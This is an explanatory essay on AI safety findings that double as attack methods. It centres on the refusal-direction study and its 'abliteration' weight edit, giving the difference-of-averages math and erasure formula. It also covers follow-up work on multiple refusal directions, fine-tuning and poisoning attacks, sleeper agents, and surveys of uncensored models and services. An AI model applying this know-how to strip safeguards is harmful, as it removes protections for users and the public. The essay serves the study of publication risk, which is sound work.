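# Alignment and interpretability findings that double as attack recipes

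## What makes a safety finding an attack recipe?

Companies train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm. Much AI safety research studies how well that training holds, usually by trying to break it. Researchers look for inputs that get past it, trace which part of a model's internal computation produces a refusal, or retrain a model until it stops refusing. They publish their results so that developers can make the training more robust, but people who want a model without refusals can read the same papers. Such a result is a dual-use finding, meaning that it helps both those who protect a system and those who attack it.

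### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. This training doesn't give it a settled habit of refusing. Given a dangerous question, a base model will often continue with something that looks like an answer, because its training text contained many questions followed by answers.

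The refusals come from post-training, a second stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how it works. Developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on a small, chosen set of examples, which can include harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's replies and training makes the ones they liked more likely and the others less likely. Most developers add adversarial training. They write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and train the model to refuse those too. This defence depends on attacks because developers can train only against failures they have examples of. One effort the report cites collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading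 models.

Refusal training mostly leaves a model's knowledge intact. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison generally still contains the relevant chemistry. To remove that knowledge, developers need other methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or "unlearning", which tries to suppress the knowledge after training. Otherwise, anyone who disables the refusals gains access to it, so a paper about refusals can matter to an attacker even if it contains no dangerous knowledge itself.

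### Weights, activations and access

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. A large model has billions of weights, which are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterward. In practice, the weights are the model. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without anything else from the company that made it.

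Activations, by contrast, change with every text. As a sentence passes through the network, each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. An activation is this vector at one layer for one piece of text. If the vector has *n* numbers, we can picture the activation as a point in *n*-dimensional space. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks from the inside. One of the field's working hypotheses is that the concepts a model has learned correspond to directions in that space. If so, a researcher can look for a concept's direction and push activations along it or away from it.

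A person at a chat window has only black-box access, meaning they can send text to the model and read its replies. White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change to any weight or input would alter the output. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need white-box access because it lets them mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The same access would let anyone else do these things too. A white-box attack is one that needs the weights or the internal activations.

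Some companies offer access that falls between a chat window and a downloadable model. Some let customers reach a model through code, and some let them fine-tune it by supplying examples, which the company uses to retrain a copy on its own machines. Fine-tuning blurs the boundary between chat and download access, since the customer changes the model's weights without seeing them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used this kind of fine-tuning to remove a closed model's protections.

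### Why nobody can recall an open-weight release

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, so white-box attacks on them target systems fairly close to the frontier.

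A way around a model's safeguards is harder to fix when the model is open-weight. A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it or add a filter for every user at once, and can watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the old file down, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real obstacle for casual users, but this does little to stop a motivated person who kept a copy or knows someone who did. Anyone who runs a private copy can also leave out filters that sit outside the model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models have a larger attack surface than closed models, and researchers have studied reliable defences for them less.

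This disrupts a practice that works fairly well elsewhere in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after it is fixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends much the same for detailed analyses of how deployed models fail. The advice is sound for hosted models, but developers can't fix weights that other people have already downloaded, so delaying publication can protect at most the next release.

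Much of this research would be very hard to do without open weights. Few people outside the large companies can inspect the activations of a closed model, so academics study models they can download, using the same weights an attacker would alter. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that malicious users may be able to develop an attack on an open-weight model that then succeeds against a similar closed one.

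### Dual use and marginal uplift

The vocabulary of dual-use research comes from biology. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007) explains that the dilemma arises because the same research can serve both good and bad purposes, and that researchers face it because of what other people may do with their work. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, applies the idea to AI, along with "dual use research of concern", a narrower category that biologists reserve for the worrying cases. Some narrowing is necessary because almost any account of how a safeguard works might help somebody defeat it, so the label "dual-use" alone does not distinguish the worrying findings from the rest.

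Marginal uplift, meaning what a publication adds to what attackers could already do, is a more useful measure. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the same reasoning to model releases, defining marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For a paper, the baseline is the world without it, including whatever attackers already knew and whatever they would soon have found for themselves.

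How much a paper helps an attacker is hard to measure because it depends on who is reading and on what is already public. A paper saves a month for an expert who would have found the same trick in that time, but someone who would never have found it depends on the paper entirely. Each new paper also changes the baseline. Each of ten papers may add little to what the previous ones had made public, while the ten together add a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the same warning about successive model releases whose individual risks all look acceptable.

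### Four things a paper can hand over

Papers differ in how much work they leave for a reader who wants to exploit a weakness. At minimum, a paper reveals that the weakness exists. This helps because people search harder once they know there is something to find, but the reader must still work out how to exploit it, which takes research skill. A description of the method leaves only the engineering. Working code leaves little to do beyond running it. A finished artefact, such as a set of altered weights or a ready-made dataset, may leave nothing to do beyond downloading it.

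These steps are getting easier. A competent engineer can turn a clear description into code, and AI agents can do more and more of that work. The *International AI Safety Report* includes an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every seven months. Withholding code therefore delays attackers less than it used to.

Defenders need some of the four more than others. A developer who knows only the finding may start to rethink a safeguard, but needs the method to check the finding. Shared code and data make it much easier to compare defences. The altered weights are the hardest to justify publishing, since a defender with the code can usually produce them, and they are also what an unskilled attacker would want most.

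*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), a study of how safety training fails on cybersecurity requests, illustrates how researchers decide what to release. Aiming for "transparency without enablement", the authors publish the findings and the method, promise the code, evaluation framework and datasets, and withhold the model weights. They argue that uncensored versions of leading models are readily available on Hugging Face, so their work gives attackers little extra help. This is fair up to a point, but if such models are so easy to find, releasing the weights would also have added little, and there is much less reason to withhold them. The argument also does not cover what is new in the paper, a way to alter a model's safety behaviour in one domain while leaving its other ethical limits in place, which an attacker would not learn from earlier uncensored models.

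*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also identifies a weakness in current models. Refusal tends to rest on one dominant internal feature, so suppressing that feature even partly can disable the whole safeguard. The paper proposes training models so that refusal survives the loss of any one such feature. It releases no new jailbreak techniques or model-specific vulnerabilities, but it acknowledges that explaining how a safeguard fails can itself make the safeguard easier to bypass. A reader with no technical skill gains almost nothing from this paper but could do rather more with a program and its data. An expert might benefit from either.

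### Misuse and the older worry about capabilities

People who worry about publishing interpretability research have often feared that understanding networks better would help companies build more powerful ones sooner, rather than that the findings would help attackers. Bereska and Gavves list capability gains and dual use as separate risks, and the two require different evidence.

H3, a language-model design from December 2022 that can handle longer texts than the standard one, gave the older worry some substance. According to the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, its designers drew on an interpretability study by Anthropic. The post's author doubted that H3 itself would matter much, and one respondent knew of no advance derived from interpretability research that had lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes the opposite view,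 crediting sustained study of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a text to one another) with many fundamental improvements. A commenter on another post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, argued that publishing must favour safety on balance because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities.

Whatever the merits of that argument, it gives no comfort about misuse. An interpretability result speeds up AI only if it adds something to what thousands of well-funded engineers are already trying. A result about refusals has no such competition to beat. It has only to work on some model that people can download, and the person who uses it need not advance the state of the art in anything. (A further worry, the subject of *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), concerns people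 who would use alignment methods to control what models say. The attackers at issue here want those controls off.)

### Five lines of research

Work on the refusal direction found that removing a single direction in activation space stops a model from refusing. Editing a model's weights to do this, without ordinary retraining, is popularly called abliteration. Researchers who study jailbreaks try to explain why certain inputs defeat refusal training, and such an explanation can suggest how to build a better attack. Fine-tuning experiments measure how little retraining it takes to undo a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues did this to a large Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing, as summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. In data-poisoning experiments, researchers plant examples in training data to see what it takes to make the trained model misbehave,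 sometimes through a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers also build model organisms, which are models with a deliberate flaw to study. Barez and colleagues describe one example, "sleeper agents", whose deceptive behaviour stayed hidden from standard behavioural tests but left traces in the activations.

In each case the question is whether publication helps defenders more than it adds to what attackers can already do, and whether publishing less, such as the method without the code, would have kept most of the defensive value while helping attackers less. Biology offers no ready-made scale for weighing these. The World Health Organization acknowledges in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that no international standard exists for analysing the risks and benefits of dual-use research. Each finding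 therefore has to be judged by who used it, what they did with it, and how much of that they could have done anyway.

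## What did the refusal-direction study find?

By 2023, researchers knew that they could shift a language model towards a topic or a sentiment by adding the right vector to its activations. Nina Panickssery proposed looking for a vector that controls refusal, and Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began the search in a small Llama 2 model. The work grew into *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 models and reported that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal in each of them.

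"Mediated" here means that refusal depends on the direction and that the direction is enough to cause refusal. The models rarely refuse when the direction is removed, and they refuse even harmless requests when it is added. Removing or adding a pattern that merely accompanied refusals would have neither effect.

### The direction as a difference of averages

The mathematics is simple. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests, records an activation for each and takes the average, *μ*. A set of harmless requests gives another average, *ν*. The refusal direction is the difference between the two:

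*r* = *μ* − *ν*

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one request, such as its topic and wording, so the difference between the two averages mainly reflects what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

Erasure uses only the direction of *r*, so the researcher first shrinks or stretches it to length 1 and writes the result as *r̂*. For any activation *x*, the dot product *r̂* · *x* (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) measures how far *x* extends along that direction. Erasure subtracts exactly that much:

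*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

The new activation *x*′ has no component along the refusal direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation had only two coordinates. The harmful requests average (7, 1) and the harmless ones (4, −3), so *r* = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 units along this direction. Erasure subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (4, −3), which is the harmless average. The harmless average itself extends 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 units, so erasure leaves it alone. (I​n a real model the harmless average usually has some component along *r̂* too, and erasure removes it from both.)

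A particular harmful request at (11, −2) also extends 5 units along *r̂*, and erasure moves it to (8, −6). It no longer differs from the harmless average along the refusal direction, but it is still twice as far out in the perpendicular direction. The remaining difference represents everything else the model has computed about the request, including what the user is asking for. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, erasing one direction leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged, which helps explain how a model can stop refusing and still answer competently.

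Adding *r* has the opposite effect. The harmless average becomes (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1), so the rest of the network receives the activation of a typical harmful request.

The erasure described above has to be repeated each time the model runs. Arditi and colleagues also proved that a permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. The edited model is an ordinary file that needs no special software, and the finding later spread in this form. Unlike earlier methods based on fine-tuning, the edit requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

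### What happened in the 13 models

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different kinds of safety training, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one company's method. The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, in ten categories that include fraud, malware and physical harm. None of these requests had been used to compute the direction.

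Each reply received two scores. One was based on whether the reply contained stock phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot". The other came from Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. In Llama 3 8B (8B means 8 billion parameters), erasing the direction cut the refusal score from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

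The gap between 1% and 15% matters because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. When asked for bomb-making instructions, an edited Gemma model produced something close to a bath bomb recipe. Other replies opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content, so matching refusal phrases alone can overstate or understate how many replies are harmful.

In the opposite test, adding the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests made them begin refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models seemed to treat the request as harmful and then invent a reason.

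After the refusal direction was erased, Llama 3 8B could still easily repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so erasure does not simply prevent a model from producing the words of a refusal. The edited model could also still tell which requests it was supposed to decline. When given a list of requests and asked which it would reject, it picked out the same objectionable ones as the original model, though its explanations no longer made much sense.

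### What the edit cost

The edit left most general abilities intact. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, compared with 79.9% before the edit, and its scores in science and school mathematics changed by less than half a point. Two of the 13 models got measurably worse on some tests. Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points in school mathematics, and Yi 34B lost a little over a point on two benchmarks.

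TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, was the consistent exception, with scores falling by between 1.0 and 5.9 points in all 13 models. Its questions touch on conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, and the paper suggests that these are close to the kinds of questions models refuse. When asked why the government hides the truth that UFOs are alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited version gave reasons for the secrecy. Models may use some of the same internal mechanisms to contradict a user as they do to refuse a request.

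### Why Llama 2 resisted, until the system prompt went

To compare their edit with other jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a benchmark from which they took 159 harmful requests. Its rules call for each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The authors also ran the test without one. The attack success rates were:

| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
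|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the default prompts doesn't seem to explain why attack success collapsed in Llama 2 but not in Qwen. Llama 2's prompt contains long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered success only from 79.2% to 75.5% in Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% in Qwen 14B.

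The study then tested 12 different system prompts on both 7B models. Success averaged 30.0% on Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across prompts, and 76.7% on Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama 2 therefore seems unusually responsive to system prompts, and an instruction can restore much of the refusal that the edit removed. The study left open why the two models differ.

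A later paper, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), offers part of an answer. It separated refusals that come from safety training from refusals that a model gives because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. In two small models, erasing the safety direction stopped the safety refusals but had little effect on the refusals that came from a blanket instruction. Instructions can evidently produce refusals that the refusal direction doesn't control, and Llama 2's prompt may work partly that way. The explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because erasure still worked on both models when the instruction was to decline only harmful requests, which is closer to what Llama 2's prompt says.

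The figures without a system prompt matter more for judging the method's danger, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt. Llama 2's 22.6% was measured with the prompt in place.

### Does it hold in a much larger model?

Arditi and colleagues described their paper as an existence proof and acknowledged that the result might not carry over to larger, proprietary or future models. Their method for extracting the direction relied on rules of thumb and was probably not the best available. They considered all their measures of model coherence flawed in some way. They analyzed only one adversarial suffix (a string of odd text that defeats refusal) on one model, and they did not know what the direction means.

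Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) later repeated the basic experiment in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. Erasing the direction in Llama 3.1 8B reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model refused no plainly benign requests before or after. This confirms the effect, although the model answered about a third of the harmful requests even before the erasure.

The question of scale got a direct test in September 2026. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, applied a single-direction edit to GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with about 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model in the original study. Its internal design also differs considerably from theirs. On seven sets of harmful requests, the share that the model refused changed as follows:

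| Benchmark | Before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 97% | 8% | 89 |
| AdvBench | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| JailbreakBench | 94% | 15% | 79 |
| HarmBench | 92% | 17% | 75 |
| StrongREJECT | 99% | 38% | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 51% | 10% | 41 |

The unedited model refused only about half of ForbiddenQuestions, many of which are sensitive rather than harmful, so the low end of the 41-to-89-point range does not show resistance to the method. SimpleSafetyTests is a better guide to where the method is less effective, since nearly half of the original refusals remained there.

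Erasing any direction from a model's weights might make it refuse less, so Shi and colleagues also erased a random direction perpendicular to the refusal direction as a control. The model still refused 98.7% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 99.3% for the unedited model and 32.0% when they erased the refusal direction in the same way. They tested only one random direction, but the difference is large. They detected no change on four tests of general ability, although their sample was small enough that they could have missed a drop of up to 3.7 points on MMLU.

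The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. On StrongREJECT, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate and harassment, but only 15% about illegal goods and services. On HarmBench, it refused none of 31 requests about cybercrime and 3 of 19 about chemical and biological topics. These samples are small, but the results are still worrying because the edit removed most refusals in two areas where misuse could do the gravest damage.

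The study fitted sets of up to 12 directions on requests about violence, sex and hate alone, to check whether these subjects, where refusals had persisted, had a direction of their own. No set removed all of the remaining refusals, and between 20% and 47% survived. Those refusals may depend on something other than a handful of directions, though nobody yet knows what. The results come from a single model, and an AI judge rather than human readers decided what counted as a refusal. Outsiders still can't answer the question of scale for closed models.

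### What the direction might represent

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of removing or adding the vector. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the vector could represent something else, such as harm or danger, and one of their results suggests that it might. They took the direction from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, which have had no safety training. Harmful requests already produced activations with a strong component along it, and harmless ones did not. Safety training appears to link refusal to a distinction between harmful and harmless text that is already present in the base model.

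*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the concentration of refusal to repetitive training examples, which tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. When every example pushes the model towards the same opening, the resulting changes to its activations also point in much the same direction. Stable rank, a quantity from linear algebra, measures how widely such changes spread. For the opening words themselves, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so it is 1 if every refusal starts identically and 4 if four openings are equally common.

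Labunets found that more varied openings could raise the stable rank of the changes inside the network and make refusal harder to erase. The evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters, so the causal link is tentative. The finding is compatible with the base-model result, since a model could already represent harm while its training determined how narrowly refusal depends on that representation.

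Models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, such as a request to translate a sentence that mentions a poison. Maskey and colleagues found that the directions for these mistaken refusals vary with the task and overlap only partly with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Erasing the harmful-request direction reduced both kinds of refusal, but it removed more of the correct refusals than of the mistaken ones. Someone who erases it to make a model less cautious therefore also loses much of the model's protection against harmful requests.

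### One direction or several?

In February 2025, eight months after the original paper, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues challenged the idea that refusal has only one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used optimisation to search for vectors that had the right effects, instead of computing them from averages. They found families of these vectors, which they call concept cones.

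A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative amounts. With two starting directions, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, which contains infinitely many directions. Erasing any direction in the cone should make the model answer requests it used to refuse, and adding any of them should make it refuse. The study found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in these cones worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

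Two directions can be perpendicular without being separate mechanisms. Erasing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers transform what they receive in ways that simple geometry doesn't capture. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which erasing either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer.

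Several refusal directions met even this standard. Each new one tended to be less effective than those before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, erasing several together increased the attack success rate, which suggests that they work through different mechanisms. The paper notes that all of the directions were optimised towards the same target answers, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. The search may also have missed other directions.

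In February 2026 a third group, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Their paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sorted refusals into 11 categories. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others had nothing to do with harm, such as refusals of requests that the model can't carry out or that leave out information it needs. They computed a direction for each category with the original study's method and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

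Yet adding nearly any of these directions to the activations of three models raised refusals of harmful requests towards 100%, and raised refusals of benign requests too. The directions differed in how they made a model refuse. One made it stress that it isn't human, another made it say tersely that it didn't understand, and others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

Erasing directions revealed differences between the categories. Erasing the direction for any one category led Gemma 2 9B to accept at most 14.1% of the harmful requests it had refused. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories led it to accept 81.1%. Erasing the mixed direction also had the largest effect in Llama 3 8B (69.5%) and Qwen 7B (87.1%).

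### How one direction can control many

These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because how a model represents refusal is a separate question from what it takes to change its behaviour. Joad and colleagues examined the representation with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features that recur across all kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular subjects or styles. Each category's direction is a different mixture of the two.

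Another invented example shows why this produces the pattern they saw. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, measured from the harmless average. The first represents the shared core of refusal, the second represents features specific to crime, and the third represents features specific to medical advice. Requests about crime average (8, 6, 0) and requests for medical advice average (8, 0, 6). These two directions differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.64, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 8. Either will therefore make the model refuse, and the second and third coordinates affect only how it phrases the refusal.

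Erasure depends more on which requests the direction was computed from. Erasing the crime direction from the medical average lowers the first coordinate from 8 to about 2.9, which may still be enough for a refusal. Erasing the average of the two directions, (8, 3, 3), instead lowers the first coordinate to exactly 0 for both crime and medical requests. A direction computed from varied requests works broadly because averaging shrinks the category-specific parts and leaves the shared part at full strength. The original study drew its harmful requests from several collections, which may be one reason its single direction worked so well.

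The cones need a further explanation, because perpendicular directions have no shared component to erase. A refusal may need several signals at once, which would explain why erasing any one of several directions is enough to reduce refusals. This can't be the full explanation, because in Gemma 2 2B erasing several independent directions reduced refusals more than erasing one.

The October 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues support this reading of the debate. They found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals reliably and that adding more brings little improvement. Different methods of calculation produced different directions that worked about equally well. For refusals that follow from a general instruction to refuse, even five directions were not enough. The tests covered only two models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The original finding holds as a claim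 that one direction is enough to switch off most safety refusals, but not as a claim that refusal has only one direction or that every kind of refusal works the same way.

Having several refusal directions therefore protects a model less than their number suggests, because in today's models, when one mechanism fails, the others mostly fail too. The more accurate geometry has also improved the attack. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation switched off refusal about as well as the original kind, with 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

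## How was the refusal-direction finding used after publication?

Arditi and colleagues first described the refusal direction in a forum post in April 2024 and published the full paper in June. The post included the method and code for a working demonstration. The researchers also discussed whether to publish, and saw no new risk because earlier research had shown that anyone could cheaply fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model. The base versions of the models they studied, which had no safety training, were also public.

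Readers soon discussed in the comments how to apply the method to Llama 3, then a new model, and how to save the altered version. The technique became known as "abliteration", a tutorial popularised it, and altered models accumulated on Hugging Face. One of the paper's supervisors later admitted misjudging the demand, having expected anyone who wanted a model without refusals to fine-tune one. Many people preferred the new method because it was easier and cheaper, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it. The supervisor still believed that such models would have been available anyway, since one skilled person can alter an open-weight model and everyone else can copy the result.

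### Counting the altered models

The best evidence on what followed is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts a model as uncensored if someone has deliberately weakened its safety behaviour by abliteration, fine-tuning or a related technique. The survey found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of them. Compression stores the weights less precisely, which makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

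Mostly different people make the originals and the compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. Some run semi-automated systems that take requests from users.

The copies make uncensored models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, compressed versions remain under other accounts and on other sites. One of the three largest copiers, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models still circulate. Acting against a few large copiers would affect more of the supply than acting against the many small producers.

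### What the jump in November 2025 shows

For the first year and a half, abliteration required some knowledge of how a language model works internally. In November 2025 a programmer released a free tool that reduced the work to a single command. Producers used it to make 132 originals that month, more than half of the month's total. They had published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the release, and published about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report in May that removing guardrails, once slow work for experts, had become dramatically more accessible and popular.

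The jump came 17 months after the paper, so publishing the method did not directly cause it. But the tool automates that method, and without the paper the tool's developer would have had to discover it or automate a different one. The tool brought in people who would never have worked from the paper, and the number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool may not account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of the new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout the period after its release, other methods still produced about 155 a month, well above the old average of 89. Some of those may also have come from the tool, because 21% of all the originals in the survey have no indication of how they were made. An average over 22 months also hides any growth that was already under way.

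How many different models the tool reaches, and how quickly, matters more than how many altered versions it produces. An attacker needs only one capable model, and the thousandth altered version of a small chatbot adds almost nothing, so a fourfold rise in output does not make the danger four times greater. One producer used the tool on 72 families of models in 79 days. At that pace, a newly released open-weight model may have an uncensored version before its developer has learned much about how people misuse it.

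People continued to use fine-tuning throughout. One prolific producer had been training models on data with the refusals filtered out since January 2024, three months before the forum post. This supports the supervisor's view that uncensored models would have existed anyway, but it does not show that there would have been as many or that they would have appeared as soon after each release.

### Applications built on them

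10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious.

That broad category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. The survey labelled all other applications ambiguous and had no category for clearly legitimate ones, so its results don't show whether the other 75% are harmless or suspicious. An AI model sorted the applications in a single pass. Nobody checked its decisions against human judgement, and the survey gives no error rate.

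Counting repositories is also a poor way to measure use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. That is an average of seven each, and many of the applications are probably small personal projects. The survey can overstate the harm from the malicious programs it found, since some may never have harmed anyone, and it can miss harm from working tools that criminals have good reason not to publish.

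In mid-2024, programmers were creating about 30 applications a month based on uncensored models. By late 2025, they were creating between 140 and 188 a month. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared, as a registry that lets programmers install a model with one command was maturing. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that registry, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The difficulty of installing uncensored models seems to have limited their use more than a shortage of them did. However, the survey doesn't compare these projects with applications built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied in the same period for the same reasons.

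### Evidence from cybercrime

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for criminal use more directly. To find uncensored models, they started with models and training datasets of known status, mapped which models derived from which others, and trained a classifier to infer the status of the rest. By July 2025 they had identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face.

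This number is much larger than the later survey's 3,471 because it includes compressed copies and models that never had safety training to remove. The most popular entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, and presumably few of the people who downloaded it wanted help with a crime. The earliest entries date from March 2022. One of them, GPT-J, reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot marketed on underground forums. So two years before anyone published the refusal direction, criminals already had models that would not refuse, although those models were far weaker than today's.

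The researchers asked a sample of 84 uncensored models and 22 safety-trained ones 55 harmful questions. The uncensored models answered 69% without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for the safety-trained models. On questions about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%. AI judges rated the uncensored models' answers above 4 on a five-point scale of harmfulness and the safety-trained models' answers below 2. The scale does not measure whether the malware would run.

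On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions for building their own substitutes for paid criminal chatbots. The study also found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, some of which offered sexual role-play involving children. These findings are better evidence of harmful intent than a count of repositories, but there were only 32 listings, and a listing doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Abliteration was also only one of several methods used to make the models in the study, so this activity can't all be attributed to the refusal-direction paper.

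### A company that sells the missing refusals

Businesses also entered the market. 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and sold access to it alongside mainstream models. Volunteers then made 73 compressed copies of the commissioned model, as they do with hobbyists' models.

A startup in Palo Alto named itself Abliteration, after the technique. According to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company launched an altered version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026, within weeks of the original's release by the Chinese developer Z.ai. Customers query the model through a web browser or their own programs, so they don't need the skill to edit the weights or the hardware to run them.

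The company advertises the model for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming (attacking a system to test it) and testing AI agents. A co-founder argues in SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models* that defenders must be able to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". A spokesperson told Wright that the models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company can evidently set limits, but it has chosen to set few. The service complied when TechCrunch asked it for code to steal saved passwords and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen.

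Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Federal checks of new models before release were voluntary and exempted open-source models. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen predicted a grey market of companies selling similar products.

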